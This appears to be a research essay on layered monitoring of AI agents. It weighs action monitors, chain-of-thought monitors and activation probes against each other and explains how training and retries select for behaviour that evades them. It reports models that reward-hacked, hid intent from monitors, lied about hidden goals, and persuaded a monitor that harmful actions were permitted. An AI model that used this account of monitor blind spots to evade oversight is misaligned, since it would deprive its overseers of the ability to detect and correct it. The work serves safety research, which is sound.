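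An average over all tests doesn't show which cases benefit most from reading the reasoning. According to OpenAI, highly destructive actions are often incriminating enough for an action monitor to flag on its own. Deliberately poor work on safety research is much harder to spot, because from the actions alone it looks like an honest mistake or a lack of ability. An action monitor's misses will therefore include few highly destructive actions and many cases of deliberately poor research. If reading the reasoning improves detection mainly on subtle cases, it will add more detection than the average uplift suggests. It will be less useful in practice than the average suggests if the improvement comes from obvious cases that the action monitor happened to score slightly too low.

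### METR's test with the reasoning shown and hidden

Catch rates at a fixed rate of false alarms are easier to use than g-mean² scores. METR published some in January 2026 from a prototype called SHUSHCAST, which Davies and Bearman mention as an independent benchmark. METR gave agents a main task, such as finding an election result, and a side task that the monitor wasn't told about. It used six main tasks and nine side tasks, and the side tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a list to installing a software package with a known security flaw. The monitor read the main task and the transcript and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else.

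METR set the threshold for each pairing of monitor and agent so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent did only its main task. It then counted how many completed side tasks the monitors caught. Against GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the average catch rate was 52% with the reasoning hidden and 80% with it visible, a gain of 28 points. (The summary at the top of METR's post still speaks of a gain of over 50 points. METR has corrected the figures in its results since publication.)

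If both rates applied to the same runs, the monitors with access to the reasoning must have caught at least 28 of every 48 side tasks that the others missed, so added detection would be at least 58%. It would be higher if reading the reasoning also led the monitors to miss some runs they would otherwise have caught.

The difference was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Monitors caught 72% of its side tasks with the reasoning hidden and 78% with it visible, which puts added detection at 21% or more. This may be because METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, and a summary can omit the incriminating sentence. It may also be because Claude's actions revealed its side tasks more often, which left less for the reasoning to reveal. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

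METR calls this early work. One limitation is that an agent can do several of the side tasks almost entirely in its reasoning and then write down a number or a few words. An action monitor then has almost no evidence to use, while the chain of thought may contain the whole calculation. Reading the reasoning might add less for sabotage that has to change files or permissions, which leaves more evidence in the actions. Another limitation is that, at OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI models to monitor the GPT-5 runs with visible reasoning. METR also had not trained or prompted the agents to hide their reasoning, so the test provides little evidence about agents that try to.

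### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

Reading the reasoning can also make a monitor worse. When Anthropic assessed the four incidents with misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, it replayed three through part of its offline monitoring system, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a filter. In the incident where Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions and would probably have missed the incident. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed it only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results.

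Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor accepted this and concluded that the activity was permitted, although the tool results contained considerable evidence that the model was using the real internet. Anthropic showed these results to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. The earlier argument had changed how a reader interpreted evidence that was clear enough by itself.

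An action monitor and a monitor that reads everything can therefore disagree in either direction, and Anthropic's other incidents include the opposite case. An internal research model broke into other companies' accounts, then noticed that they were real and wrote down the harm it had caused. The monitor flagged that text but none of the tool calls or results, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed the incident if the model had not described the harm. In the third incident, the monitor reading everything flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during the attack.

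A single monitor with access to the reasoning would have caught two of the three incidents. The same monitor without the reasoning would have caught Mythos 5 but probably not the research model. Running both versions and raising an alert whenever either one flagged something would have caught all three.

Three incidents are too few to establish a rate, and the percentages are shares of actions within a run, not miss rates for incidents. The comparison also covers only harmful runs. All three took place inside hacking exercises, where much of the legitimate work looks like an attack. A monitor that ignores the agent's explanations may therefore flag many harmless exercises too. Even so, the case shows that a test of uplift can give the wrong result if every misbehaving agent in it describes its actions honestly. Davies and Bearman ask developers to include at least one scenario in which the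 agent's reasoning is biased.

### One reader or two

A real monitor that reads both the actions and the reasoning forms one overall impression, in which a plausible explanation can cancel out a suspicious command. Using two separate monitors prevents this, because the action monitor never sees the explanation. A perfect monitor that read everything could never do worse than the two separate ones, because it could judge the actions and the reasoning separately and then combine the verdicts in whatever way worked best.

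If one monitor reads only the actions and another reads only the reasoning, both can miss some harm that is visible only when the two are compared. Suppose an agent's chain of thought notes that a measured improvement of 12% is probably noise, but its report presents the improvement as established. The report alone looks like an ordinary result and the chain of thought alone looks like careful work, so only a monitor that reads both can detect that the agent reported something it didn't believe.

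The following invented population of 1,000 harmful cases contains both effects:

| Where the evidence is | Cases | Action monitor | Reasoning monitor (chain of thought only) | Monitor reading everything |
|---|---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Clear in the actions | 500 | catches | misses | catches |
| Clear in the actions, but the reasoning explains it away | 200 | catches | misses | misses |
| Clear only in the reasoning | 200 | misses | catches | catches |
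| Clear only when the two are compared | 50 | misses | misses | catches |
| Nowhere | 50 | misses | misses | misses |
| Total caught | | 700 | 200 | 750 |

Of 1,000 cases, the action monitor catches 700 and the monitor that reads everything catches 750. The second monitor catches 250 of the 300 cases that the action monitor misses, an added detection of 83%, so the two together catch 950. A developer who looked only at the 5-point uplift between their individual totals might wrongly conclude that the reasoning is hardly worth reading. The monitor that reads only the chain of thought catches just 200 cases alone, but the action monitor misses all of them, so those two together catch 900, which is 150 more than the monitor that reads everything catches alone.

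In this population, the best pair is an action monitor that never sees the reasoning and a second monitor that sees everything. OpenAI's production monitoring for Astra uses a monitor that sees everything, which suits cases where the evidence comes from comparing the reasoning with the actions. Adding a monitor that sees only actions would protect it against persuasive reasoning, but would use more computation and raise more false alarms.

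Developers can also combine the monitors' scores instead of their verdicts. In *CoT Red-Handed*, Arnav, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2025) found that scoring the reasoning and the actions separately and then taking a weighted average detected sabotage better than scoring either alone. If each monitor needs a 7 to raise a flag, a case that scores 6 from both gets past the either rule, but an equally weighted average with a threshold of 5.5 would flag it. But a case that scores 9 for its actions and 1 for its reassuring reasoning averages 5, so the average would miss it and the either rule would flag it. Averaging therefore brings back some of the single reader's weakness, to a degree that depends on the weights.

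The separation also has to last beyond the first verdict. If a later filter reads the chain of thought before deciding whether to forward an action monitor's flag, the agent's explanation could still lead the filter to drop it.

### The cost in false alarms

Under the either rule, two monitors that each flag 2% of harmless runs can together flag up to 4% of them. With 100,000 harmless runs, the second monitor could add up to 2,000 flags for people to review.

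Almost any second monitor adds some detection, even a useless one. A program that flags 2% of all runs at random will catch 2% of the harmful runs that the action monitor missed. To find out whether reading the reasoning is worth it, a developer has to compare the pair with the action monitor alone at the same total false alarm rate. If the limit is 2%, the simplest way to guarantee it is to allow each monitor 1%. Both then need stricter thresholds, so each will miss more harmful runs.

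How much more depends on how the scores are distributed. Assume that each monitor's scores for harmless runs follow a bell curve, and that its scores for harmful runs follow the same curve shifted upwards, so that a threshold with 2% false alarms misses 10% of harmful runs. Raising the threshold until false alarms fall to 1% increases the miss rate to 15.6%. The pair's joint miss rate is then 15.6% × (1 − d), where d is the added detection at the stricter thresholds:

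| Arrangement | False alarms | Joint miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Action monitor alone | 2% | 10% |
| Two monitors at 2% each, independent misses | up to 4% | 1% |
| Two monitors at 1% each, independent misses | up to 2% | 2.4% |
| Two monitors at 1% each, added detection of 50% | up to 2% | 7.8% |
| Two monitors at 1% each, added detection of 36% | up to 2% | 10% |
| Two monitors at 1% each, added detection of 20% | up to 2% | 12.5% |

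Even if the two monitors' misses are fully independent, keeping false alarms at 2% makes the joint miss rate more than double the 1% that the developer would get by multiplying 10% by 10%. In this example, if the added detection is below 36%, the developer would catch more harm by giving the whole false alarm allowance to the action monitor. This break-even point would change if the curves had a different shape.

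Allowing each monitor half of the limit is cautious, because it assumes that the monitors never flag the same harmless run. If they often do, the pair will stay well below 2%. The developer can then apply both monitors to a set of harmless runs, count the runs that at least one of them flags, and relax the thresholds until that count reaches 2% of the set. This takes many harmless runs. METR used about 120 to set its 5% thresholds, so each threshold depended on roughly six runs, and METR found the thresholds noisy. With the same number of runs, a 1% threshold would depend on about one.

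METR compared monitors with and without access to the reasoning at the same 5% false alarm rate, which avoids the problem of unequal false alarms. The 28-point gain therefore applies to a developer that replaces a monitor that can't see the reasoning with one that can. A developer that ran both monitors at those thresholds, and flagged a run whenever either one did, would catch at least 80% of the side tasks and flag up to 10% of innocent runs.

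Reading the reasoning also causes false alarms that an action monitor avoids. An agent may consider a shortcut in its chain of thought and then reject it, or try one and undo it. On a set of impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor often treated harmless runs by GPT-5.6 Sol as suspicious because the chain of thought described temporary hacks that the model later reverted. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought can't check whether the agent went through with such a plan. A monitor that also reads the actions is easier to persuade, but it can make that check and so is better able to dismiss these false alarms.

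## What reading internal activations adds

An agent may leave the incriminating part of a plan out of its chain of thought, but the model still has to compute what to do next. Internals monitors check that computation for evidence. A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. A classifier trained on these numbers can learn to separate harmful requests or actions from harmless ones. Running the classifier takes very little extra computation because the model has already calculated the numbers.

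### How a linear probe works

The simplest classifier of this kind is a linear probe. To build one, a developer collects texts labelled harmful (1) or harmless (0), runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer. If x₁ to xₙ are the numbers for one token, the probe computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which lies between 0 and 1, is as close as possible to the labels. It does not change the language model. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and training gave weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. A token with activations of 0.9 and 0.3 would score 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0, which converts to 0.73. The developer averages the scores over the whole text, converts the average with the same formula, and flags the text if the result is above a threshold chosen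 on separate examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's safeguards, estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a text monitor needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Averaging over a very long prompt can hide a short harmful request, because the request hardly changes the average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes at Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests placed in long prompts. A more elaborate probe, which used the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3%.

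### The argument for independent misses

The argument for adding a probe is that it reads a different signal, the model's internal activations. A calm explanation or an ordinary-looking command can mislead a monitor that reads text. A probe doesn't interpret the text, so its misses might be only weakly correlated with the text monitor's.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proves that a perfect monitor with all the text a model has read would gain nothing from also seeing the model's activations. The model computes its activations from that text by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the same text and the same model could recompute them.

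Real text monitors miss things and often receive less text than the agent did, so a probe can still help. But some misleading material affects both the text monitor and the probe. If the false internal guide in the earlier Slack example convinces the agent that it may use any token, the agent's activations may look like those of an agent doing permitted work.

The best evidence that probes can detect something a text monitor can't comes from *Telling FIBS*, a FAR.AI study by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). The study used eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. Two of these models can write the same denial, which is true for one and a lie for the other, so a monitor given only the text can't distinguish them.

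The researchers measured how well probes detected lies by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer (50% is guessing). AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, and 63% for the worst. Asking the model a follow-up question and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie worked about as well, so reading the activations wasn't essential.

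### What a probe learns from its examples

A probe can also inherit a text monitor's mistakes through its labels. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label both its training and its test examples. Cunningham and colleagues took the labels for their main probe from a text classifier. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) took all its labels from a language model.

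If the labelling model mislabels some kind of harm as harmless, the probe learns to give it a low score, and a test labelled by the same model won't reveal the mistake. McKenzie and colleagues checked some of GPT-4o's labels by hand and found substantial agreement. Alfano and colleagues used many model calls for each label, a more careful process than their text monitors' single call, so a probe trained on such labels can outperform those monitors.

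The examples may also leave out the cases that text monitors find hardest. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, and discarded any example that it rated 4 to 7 or wasn't confident about. Alfano and colleagues split agents' transcripts into passages and left a passage unlabelled if the labelling model's possible lines of reasoning led to different verdicts. Those passages didn't count in training or testing. Both filters make the labels more reliable, but they remove cases that a text monitor would be unsure about, and a second monitor could help most with those cases.

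Another objection is that a probe may respond to topic or wording rather than intent. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and changed its rating when they removed the word "emergency". In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts mostly learned typical phrasing and trigger words. On one small model, the probes' accuracy fell from about 99% to between 8% and 25% on prompts that researchers had cleaned to control for such patterns.

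Other probes do better than this. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that identify which capabilities a request calls for. On requests with misleading wording, the probes' accuracy fell from 94% to 60% for one model, while classifiers that used only the text fell to between 36% and 39%. The probes depended partly on wording and partly on something the text classifiers didn't capture. Such a probe would probably miss some, but not all, of what a text monitor misses.

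### Results from chat safeguards

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of these and the best text monitor caught 55%. If a flag from either monitor counts, those rates are consistent with the pair missing anywhere from 2% to 45% of cases. Averaging the probe's scores with those of a text monitor often gave better results than either alone, which suggests the two made different errors. But the study reports overall accuracy and compute, not how many of the text monitor's misses the probe caught.

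Kramár and colleagues measured overall accuracy and cost, and published separate miss rates for five kinds of harmful prompt. The table compares the probe they selected with a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column is the product of the two miss rates, not a measured rate.

| Kind of harmful prompt | Probe misses | Text monitor misses | Both miss, if independent within this kind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
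| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Requests in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| Conversations that gradually become harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) | 2.4% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Prompts from automated red-teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% | 8.8% |
| Average | 16.5% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Multiplying the average miss rates of the probe and the text monitor gives a joint miss rate of 1.9%, but multiplying within each kind of input and then averaging gives 2.7%. The second figure is higher because both monitors do worst on the red-teaming prompts and the gradual conversations. The true joint miss rate is probably higher still, because difficulty also varies within each kind.

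Cunningham and colleagues came closer to testing whether the errors are independent. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get a Claude model to provide dangerous information, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers had with each other, even though all three were trained on similar data. Averaging the probe's score with the text classifier's let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than averaging two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the test data, though equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and text classifier.

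This is good evidence that a probe can complement a text classifier better than another text classifier can. But a rank correlation covers all the scores, including those far from any threshold, and the study doesn't count the attacks that the probe caught and the text classifier missed.

### Results on agents

The largest reported gain for a probe on agents comes from Alfano and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI, who looked for users misusing an agent for hacking. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a separate set, their probe caught 93.1% of 25,004 harmful passages, while a text monitor, the language model Kimi K3, caught 72.7%. The study doesn't report how the misses overlapped. But even if the text monitor missed every passage that the probe missed, the probe still caught 20.4 of every 27.3 passages that the text monitor missed, so added detection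 was at least about 75%.

That is a strong result, but the activations may not account for all of it. The probe had trained on about a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model following a prompt. A language model had also recognised every harmful passage in the test from its text, so the test contained no harm that only activations could reveal. On single requests outside a longer task, three text monitors did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

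Hollinsworth and colleagues tested for misbehaviour by the agent itself. They gave agents a main task and secretly told some to do a side task too. After each tool call, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, filled in "yes" and "no" as answers, and compared the probe's scores for the two. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on the model Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3 did. So for every 100 harmful steps, the probe caught at least 25 that Kimi K3 missed.

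Kimi K3 was an action monitor in this test, so the result doesn't show what a probe adds to a reasoning monitor. The instruction to do the side task could also have affected the agent's activations, while Kimi K3 didn't see the agent's system prompt or reasoning. A misaligned agent acting on its own would have no such instruction.

Gao's results on agents were much less encouraging. In AgentDojo, an agent receives a tool result containing a planted instruction, and the monitor has to predict whether the agent will carry it out. One probe had an AUROC of 92%, but with a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 harmful cases. A high AUROC means that harmful cases usually score above harmless ones, but they can still all score below the few highest-scoring harmless cases, which determine a strict threshold.

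Gao also compared a text-based monitor with one that combined text and activations. With thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, both caught the same 22 of the 38 cases, so adding activations caught none of the cases the text-based monitor missed. Both raised false alarms on 20% of cases instead of 10%. The test was small and used a single 7-billion-parameter model. But on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes prompts, adding activations raised detection from 38% to 64% with thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms, although the text-based monitor there was only a simple word-based classifier.

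*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) scores a probe, a language-model monitor and a simple text classifier on the same calls. The classifier has the same training data as the probe, so the design could separate the effect of training from the effect of reading activations.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, calls methods that read a model's internals a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to compensate if other kinds of monitoring get worse.

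### Cascades and parallel monitors

Because probes take so little compute, developers often use one to select what a text monitor checks, an arrangement called a cascade. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Anthropic's live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores then determined whether the response was blocked. The text classifier did not run on the other 94.5%, so it could not catch any harm in them.

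In a parallel arrangement, the text monitor reads everything and either monitor can raise a flag. The following invented population of 1,000 harmful cases shows the difference:

| Probe score | Harmful cases | Text monitor would catch | Text monitor would miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Middle | 520 | 480 | 40 |
| High | 400 | 370 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 910 | 90 |

Alone, the text monitor misses 90 cases, or 9%. In a cascade where it decides every case to which the probe gives a middle or high score, the system misses all 80 low-scoring cases and the 70 others that the text monitor misses, for a total of 150, or 15%. This cascade is another example of the both rule, with the probe's screening as the first stage.

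Kramár and colleagues use a better cascade, which flags high-scoring cases immediately and sends only the middle-scoring ones to the text monitor. In this population it misses 80 + 40 cases, or 12%. A parallel arrangement, in which the probe flags high-scoring cases and the text monitor reads every case, misses only 20 + 40, or 6%. Even with a perfect text monitor, either cascade would miss at least 8%, because the 80 low-scoring cases never reach that monitor.

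Cascades have advantages that the table leaves out. A harmless case with a low probe score can't cause a false alarm, so the developer can lower the text monitor's threshold and catch more of the harmful cases that reach it. The developer can also use the saved computation to run a stronger text monitor. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade which consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. Their error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, so the improvement doesn't measure added detection.

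A developer using a cascade can estimate part of what it misses by also sending a random sample of low-scoring traffic to the text monitor. This would reveal cases like the 60 in the table that the text monitor could have caught, but not cases like the 20 that both monitors miss. OpenAI's layered system for monitoring its own agents also begins with activation probes. If its model-based reviewer reads only what the probes pass on, improving the reviewer can't recover what the probes screen out.

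## When the monitored system adapts to both monitors

The calculations so far assume a fixed set of harmful cases, some of which happen to be hard for a monitor to catch. This assumption suits a reactor's protection system, because a reactor doesn't produce more of the emergencies its protection system handles badly. But an AI system's behaviour can change in response to its monitors. If training, repeated attempts or deliberate evasion favour behaviour that draws no flag, the cases that both monitors miss become more common, and the joint miss rate rises even though neither monitor has got worse.

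### Chance and selection

A miss occurs by chance if the monitors don't affect how often that kind of case comes up. The average joint miss rate is then the share of harm that gets through. A miss is selected if the behaviour became more common because the monitors tend to miss it.

Suppose an agent can do harm in three ways, and that the two monitors' misses are independent within each:

| Kind of harmful behaviour | Action monitor misses | Reasoning monitor misses | Both miss |
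|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear from the reasoning | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Clear from the actions | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Unclear from either | 30% | 30% | 9% |

If 45% of harmful cases are clear from the reasoning, 45% are clear from the actions and 10% are unclear from either, the joint miss rate is 0.45 × 1% + 0.45 × 1% + 0.10 × 9%, or 1.8%. Each monitor alone misses 26.4% of harmful cases, so multiplying their miss rates would give a joint miss rate of 7.0%. The developer's tests would show two monitors that complement each other unusually well.

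If the unclear behaviour comes to dominate, the joint miss rate approaches 9%, five times what the developer measured. Each monitor's own miss rate rises only from 26.4% to 30%. A developer that tested the monitors separately would see each perform slightly worse and might not suspect how much more harm the pair was missing.

If the system can choose its behaviour to evade the monitors, the relevant number is therefore the highest joint miss rate among the behaviours available to it, which is 9% here. This is lower than the product of the monitors' worst individual miss rates (50% × 50% = 25%) because no single behaviour is that hard for both. In the earlier population of easy and hard cases, where each monitor misses 82% of the hard ones, a system that chose only hard cases could raise the joint miss rate from 6.8% to 67%.

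### Selection without intent

Much of the training of AI agents uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a developer includes both monitors in the grader, so that a flagged attempt earns nothing. Suppose also that after each round, every kind of harmful behaviour becomes more or less common in proportion to how often it goes unflagged. Unclear behaviour goes unflagged nine times as often as the other two kinds, so it soon takes over:

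| Rounds of training | Unclear behaviour, as a share of harmful cases | Joint miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 8.9% |

The model doesn't need to know that the monitors exist. Evolutionary biologists describe the same process with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

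In the first round, the covariance between being unclear and going unflagged is 0.9% − 10% × 1.8%, or 0.72%. Dividing this by the average unflagged rate of 1.8% gives a 40-percentage-point rise in the unclear share, from 10% to 50%, as in the table.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a simple simulated system earned reward for the quality of its actions. The actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, closely following the equation. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, so this kind of training can't select a way past the monitors if the model never tries it.

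Developers can also create selection pressure without putting a monitor in the reward. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described using a monitor to catch reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. They used the hacks it caught to decide which flaws to fix. They point out that this removes opportunities only for the hacks the monitor catches, so training can still reinforce the others. They considered this pressure very small and had found no evidence that it had an effect.

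Another route is retrying after a monitor blocks an action. If an agent kept choosing harmful actions at random from the original mix, each would have a 1.8% chance of getting past both monitors, but the chance of at least one getting through in 20 attempts would be about 30%. Half of the actions that got through would be of the unclear kind, although only a tenth of the attempts would be. This is a reason for Codex's Auto-review instruction that a blocked agent not try anything substantively similar.

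Training might also lead a model to avoid flags more deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that working out what the grader rewards earns a high score under almost any grading scheme, so reinforcement learning should favour it. In earlier work that the paper cites, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned more about its grader as one training run went on, which is consistent with this argument. If such a model believed that a monitor affected its score, it would have a reason to avoid flags even in situations its training had not covered.

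### When a second monitor still helps

Selection weakens the case for a second monitor but doesn't eliminate it. With only the action monitor, selection would favour the behaviour that is clear from the reasoning, and the miss rate could reach 50%. Adding the reasoning monitor lowers that maximum to 9%. This improvement is proportionally smaller than in the developer's tests, where the miss rate fell from 26.4% to 1.8%, but it is still large.

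The second monitor helps most when no available behaviour is hard for both monitors to catch. If the agent could not do harm in the unclear way, the joint miss rate would be at most 1%, whatever the mix of the other two kinds. A developer might rule out the unclear behaviour by restricting the agent's permissions.

It also helps if the system is less likely to succeed at its task when it avoids both monitors. Suppose the unclear behaviour works only one time in ten, while the other two kinds always work. It then succeeds without being flagged in 0.9% of attempts, slightly less than the 1% for the other two, so selection no longer favours it.

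Training also favours harmful behaviour only if it earns more reward than honest work. If an agent completes a task honestly in 30% of attempts and honest work is never flagged, reward hacking has to succeed unflagged more than 30% of the time to earn more. With the action monitor alone, hacks that are clear from the reasoning can pass that threshold, because they go unflagged half the time. With both monitors, even hacks that are unclear from the reasoning go unflagged only 9% of the time, so training would favour honest work.

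Suppose that 10% of all attempts are harmful, in the original mix, and that every harmful attempt succeeds unless a monitor flags it. One round of training in proportion to reward then has these effects:

| | Harmful attempts | Joint miss rate | Missed harmful attempts per 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 10% | 1.8% | 180 |
| After, if honest work succeeds 30% of the time | 0.7% | 5.0% | 33 |
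| After, if honest work succeeds 1% of the time | 16.7% | 5.0% | 833 |

When honest work often succeeds, training on the monitors' verdicts raises the joint miss rate but reduces the harm that gets through, because there is much less harm to miss. When honest work hardly ever succeeds, both rise. Rewarding unflagged success is therefore most dangerous on tasks that are nearly impossible to do honestly.

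How much an agent loses by avoiding the monitors depends partly on its abilities. Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity implies that leaving a complicated plan out of the chain of thought should make the plan more likely to fail. But this penalty appears to be shrinking. In tests by AISI, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Taylor and colleagues report that some of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. A harmful behaviour that once required written reasoning may stop requiring it, and a second monitor that protected against that behaviour would then lose some of its value.

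### Training pressure on the reasoning

Baker and colleagues' work gives evidence that a reasoning monitor can improve detection before any such pressure is applied, and that training can remove this benefit. During the training of an advanced OpenAI model, two forms of reward hacking spread to nearly all of its coding tasks. A monitor given only the actions caught 60% of them, and one also given the reasoning caught 95%. The second monitor must therefore have caught at least seven eighths of the hacks that the first one missed.

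In a separate experiment, penalising a model for bad intentions visible in its reasoning taught it to hide them while it continued to misbehave. Misbehaviour became less common, though, and early in training the penalty brought only benefits. As with Astra's lower flag count, a drop in flags could mean that a model has stopped misbehaving or only that it has stopped writing about it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs contain reward hacking and the monitor catches 95% of them, producing 380 flags. If training halves the hacking but the monitor then catches only 2% of it, there are 4 flags. Flags have fallen by 99%, while missed hacks have risen from 20 to 196.

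The monitor in that experiment read only the reasoning. A separate action monitor not used in training might still have caught many of the hacks, which is a reason to keep at least one monitor out of the reward. Baker and colleagues recommend using the chain of thought for monitoring and keeping it out of the reward, even if this makes models somewhat less capable or more expensive.

However, keeping the reasoning monitor out of the reward may not be enough to protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can also make the reasoning less revealing, in two ways. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning as well. Because the output follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.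 Pressure from an action monitor can therefore raise the reasoning monitor's miss rate too. The study's two remedies improved the trade-off between monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

Reasoning can also become uninformative when training includes no monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions, and trained matching models on a correct reward for comparison. Both rewards depended only on the output. A monitor reading the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the runs in which the models hacked the reward. The models kept reasoning about the task as stated while producing outputs that violated it.

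Whether an action monitor would catch what the reasoning monitor misses depends on the task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward favoured exceeding it. In its reasoning, the model mostly discussed staying within the limit, while some of its answers were three times the permitted length. A word counter would catch that. In another task, the model had to compare two responses that people had liked equally, and the reward favoured whichever came from a Gemini model. A single biased score looks like an honest opinion, and the reasoning monitor detected almost none of the bias, so this behaviour is probably hard for both monitors to detect.

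Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model infer from past attempts what the reward actually favoured, so nobody had to know the flaw in advance. They put that description into the prompts during training. The trained models wrote more openly about the flawed reward, which improved two measures of monitorability by averages of 24 and 42 percentage points.

### Training the reasoning to be informative

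Developers can also train directly for reasoning that helps a monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the chain of thought adds no information about the output beyond what is in the prompt, no monitor can use it to predict what the model will do.

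Having some information isn't sufficient, though. Anwar and colleagues split it into two parts:

information about the output = information about the harmful property + information about everything else

A chain of thought might make a program's structure easy to predict without giving any sign that the program will contain a backdoor.

In October 2026 some of the same researchers published *Monitorability Is Trainable*, which uses this idea as a separate stage of training. For each prompt, the model produces several chains of thought and outputs. The method then compares each output's probability after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all the chains of thought for that prompt. Suppose an output has a probability of 60% after its own reasoning, and 20%, 10% and 10% after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average is 25%, so the score is log(0.60 / 0.25),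 or about 0.88, which the method then divides by the output's length. If the reasoning were so generic that the output was equally likely after all four chains of thought, the score would be log(1), or zero.

The method concentrates on improving the least informative chains of thought, where a monitor is most likely to fail. It does not use any monitor's verdicts, so it does not select for evading a particular monitor. A further penalty on changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning discourages the model from inventing a private code.

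The researchers applied the method to models they had deliberately made hard to monitor. The first row below is for a model that cheated on coding tests, and the second is for a customer-support model that denied known product defects. The last column gives the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the monitor's miss rate.

| Model | Runs with misbehaviour | Share of these the monitor caught | Runs with missed misbehaviour |
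|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 86% before, 27% after | 1% before, 37% after | about 85% before, 17% after |
| Customer support | 56% before, 25% after | 40% before, 93% after | about 34% before, 2% after |

Much of the improvement came from the models misbehaving less often, and the rest came from better detection of the misbehaviour that remained. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. In the coding test, a model trained simply to write more produced chains of thought about as long as those the method produced, but the monitor caught only 4% of its cheating. On three sets of harmful requests, the method also helped text monitors and an activation probe predict whether a model's answer would be safe.

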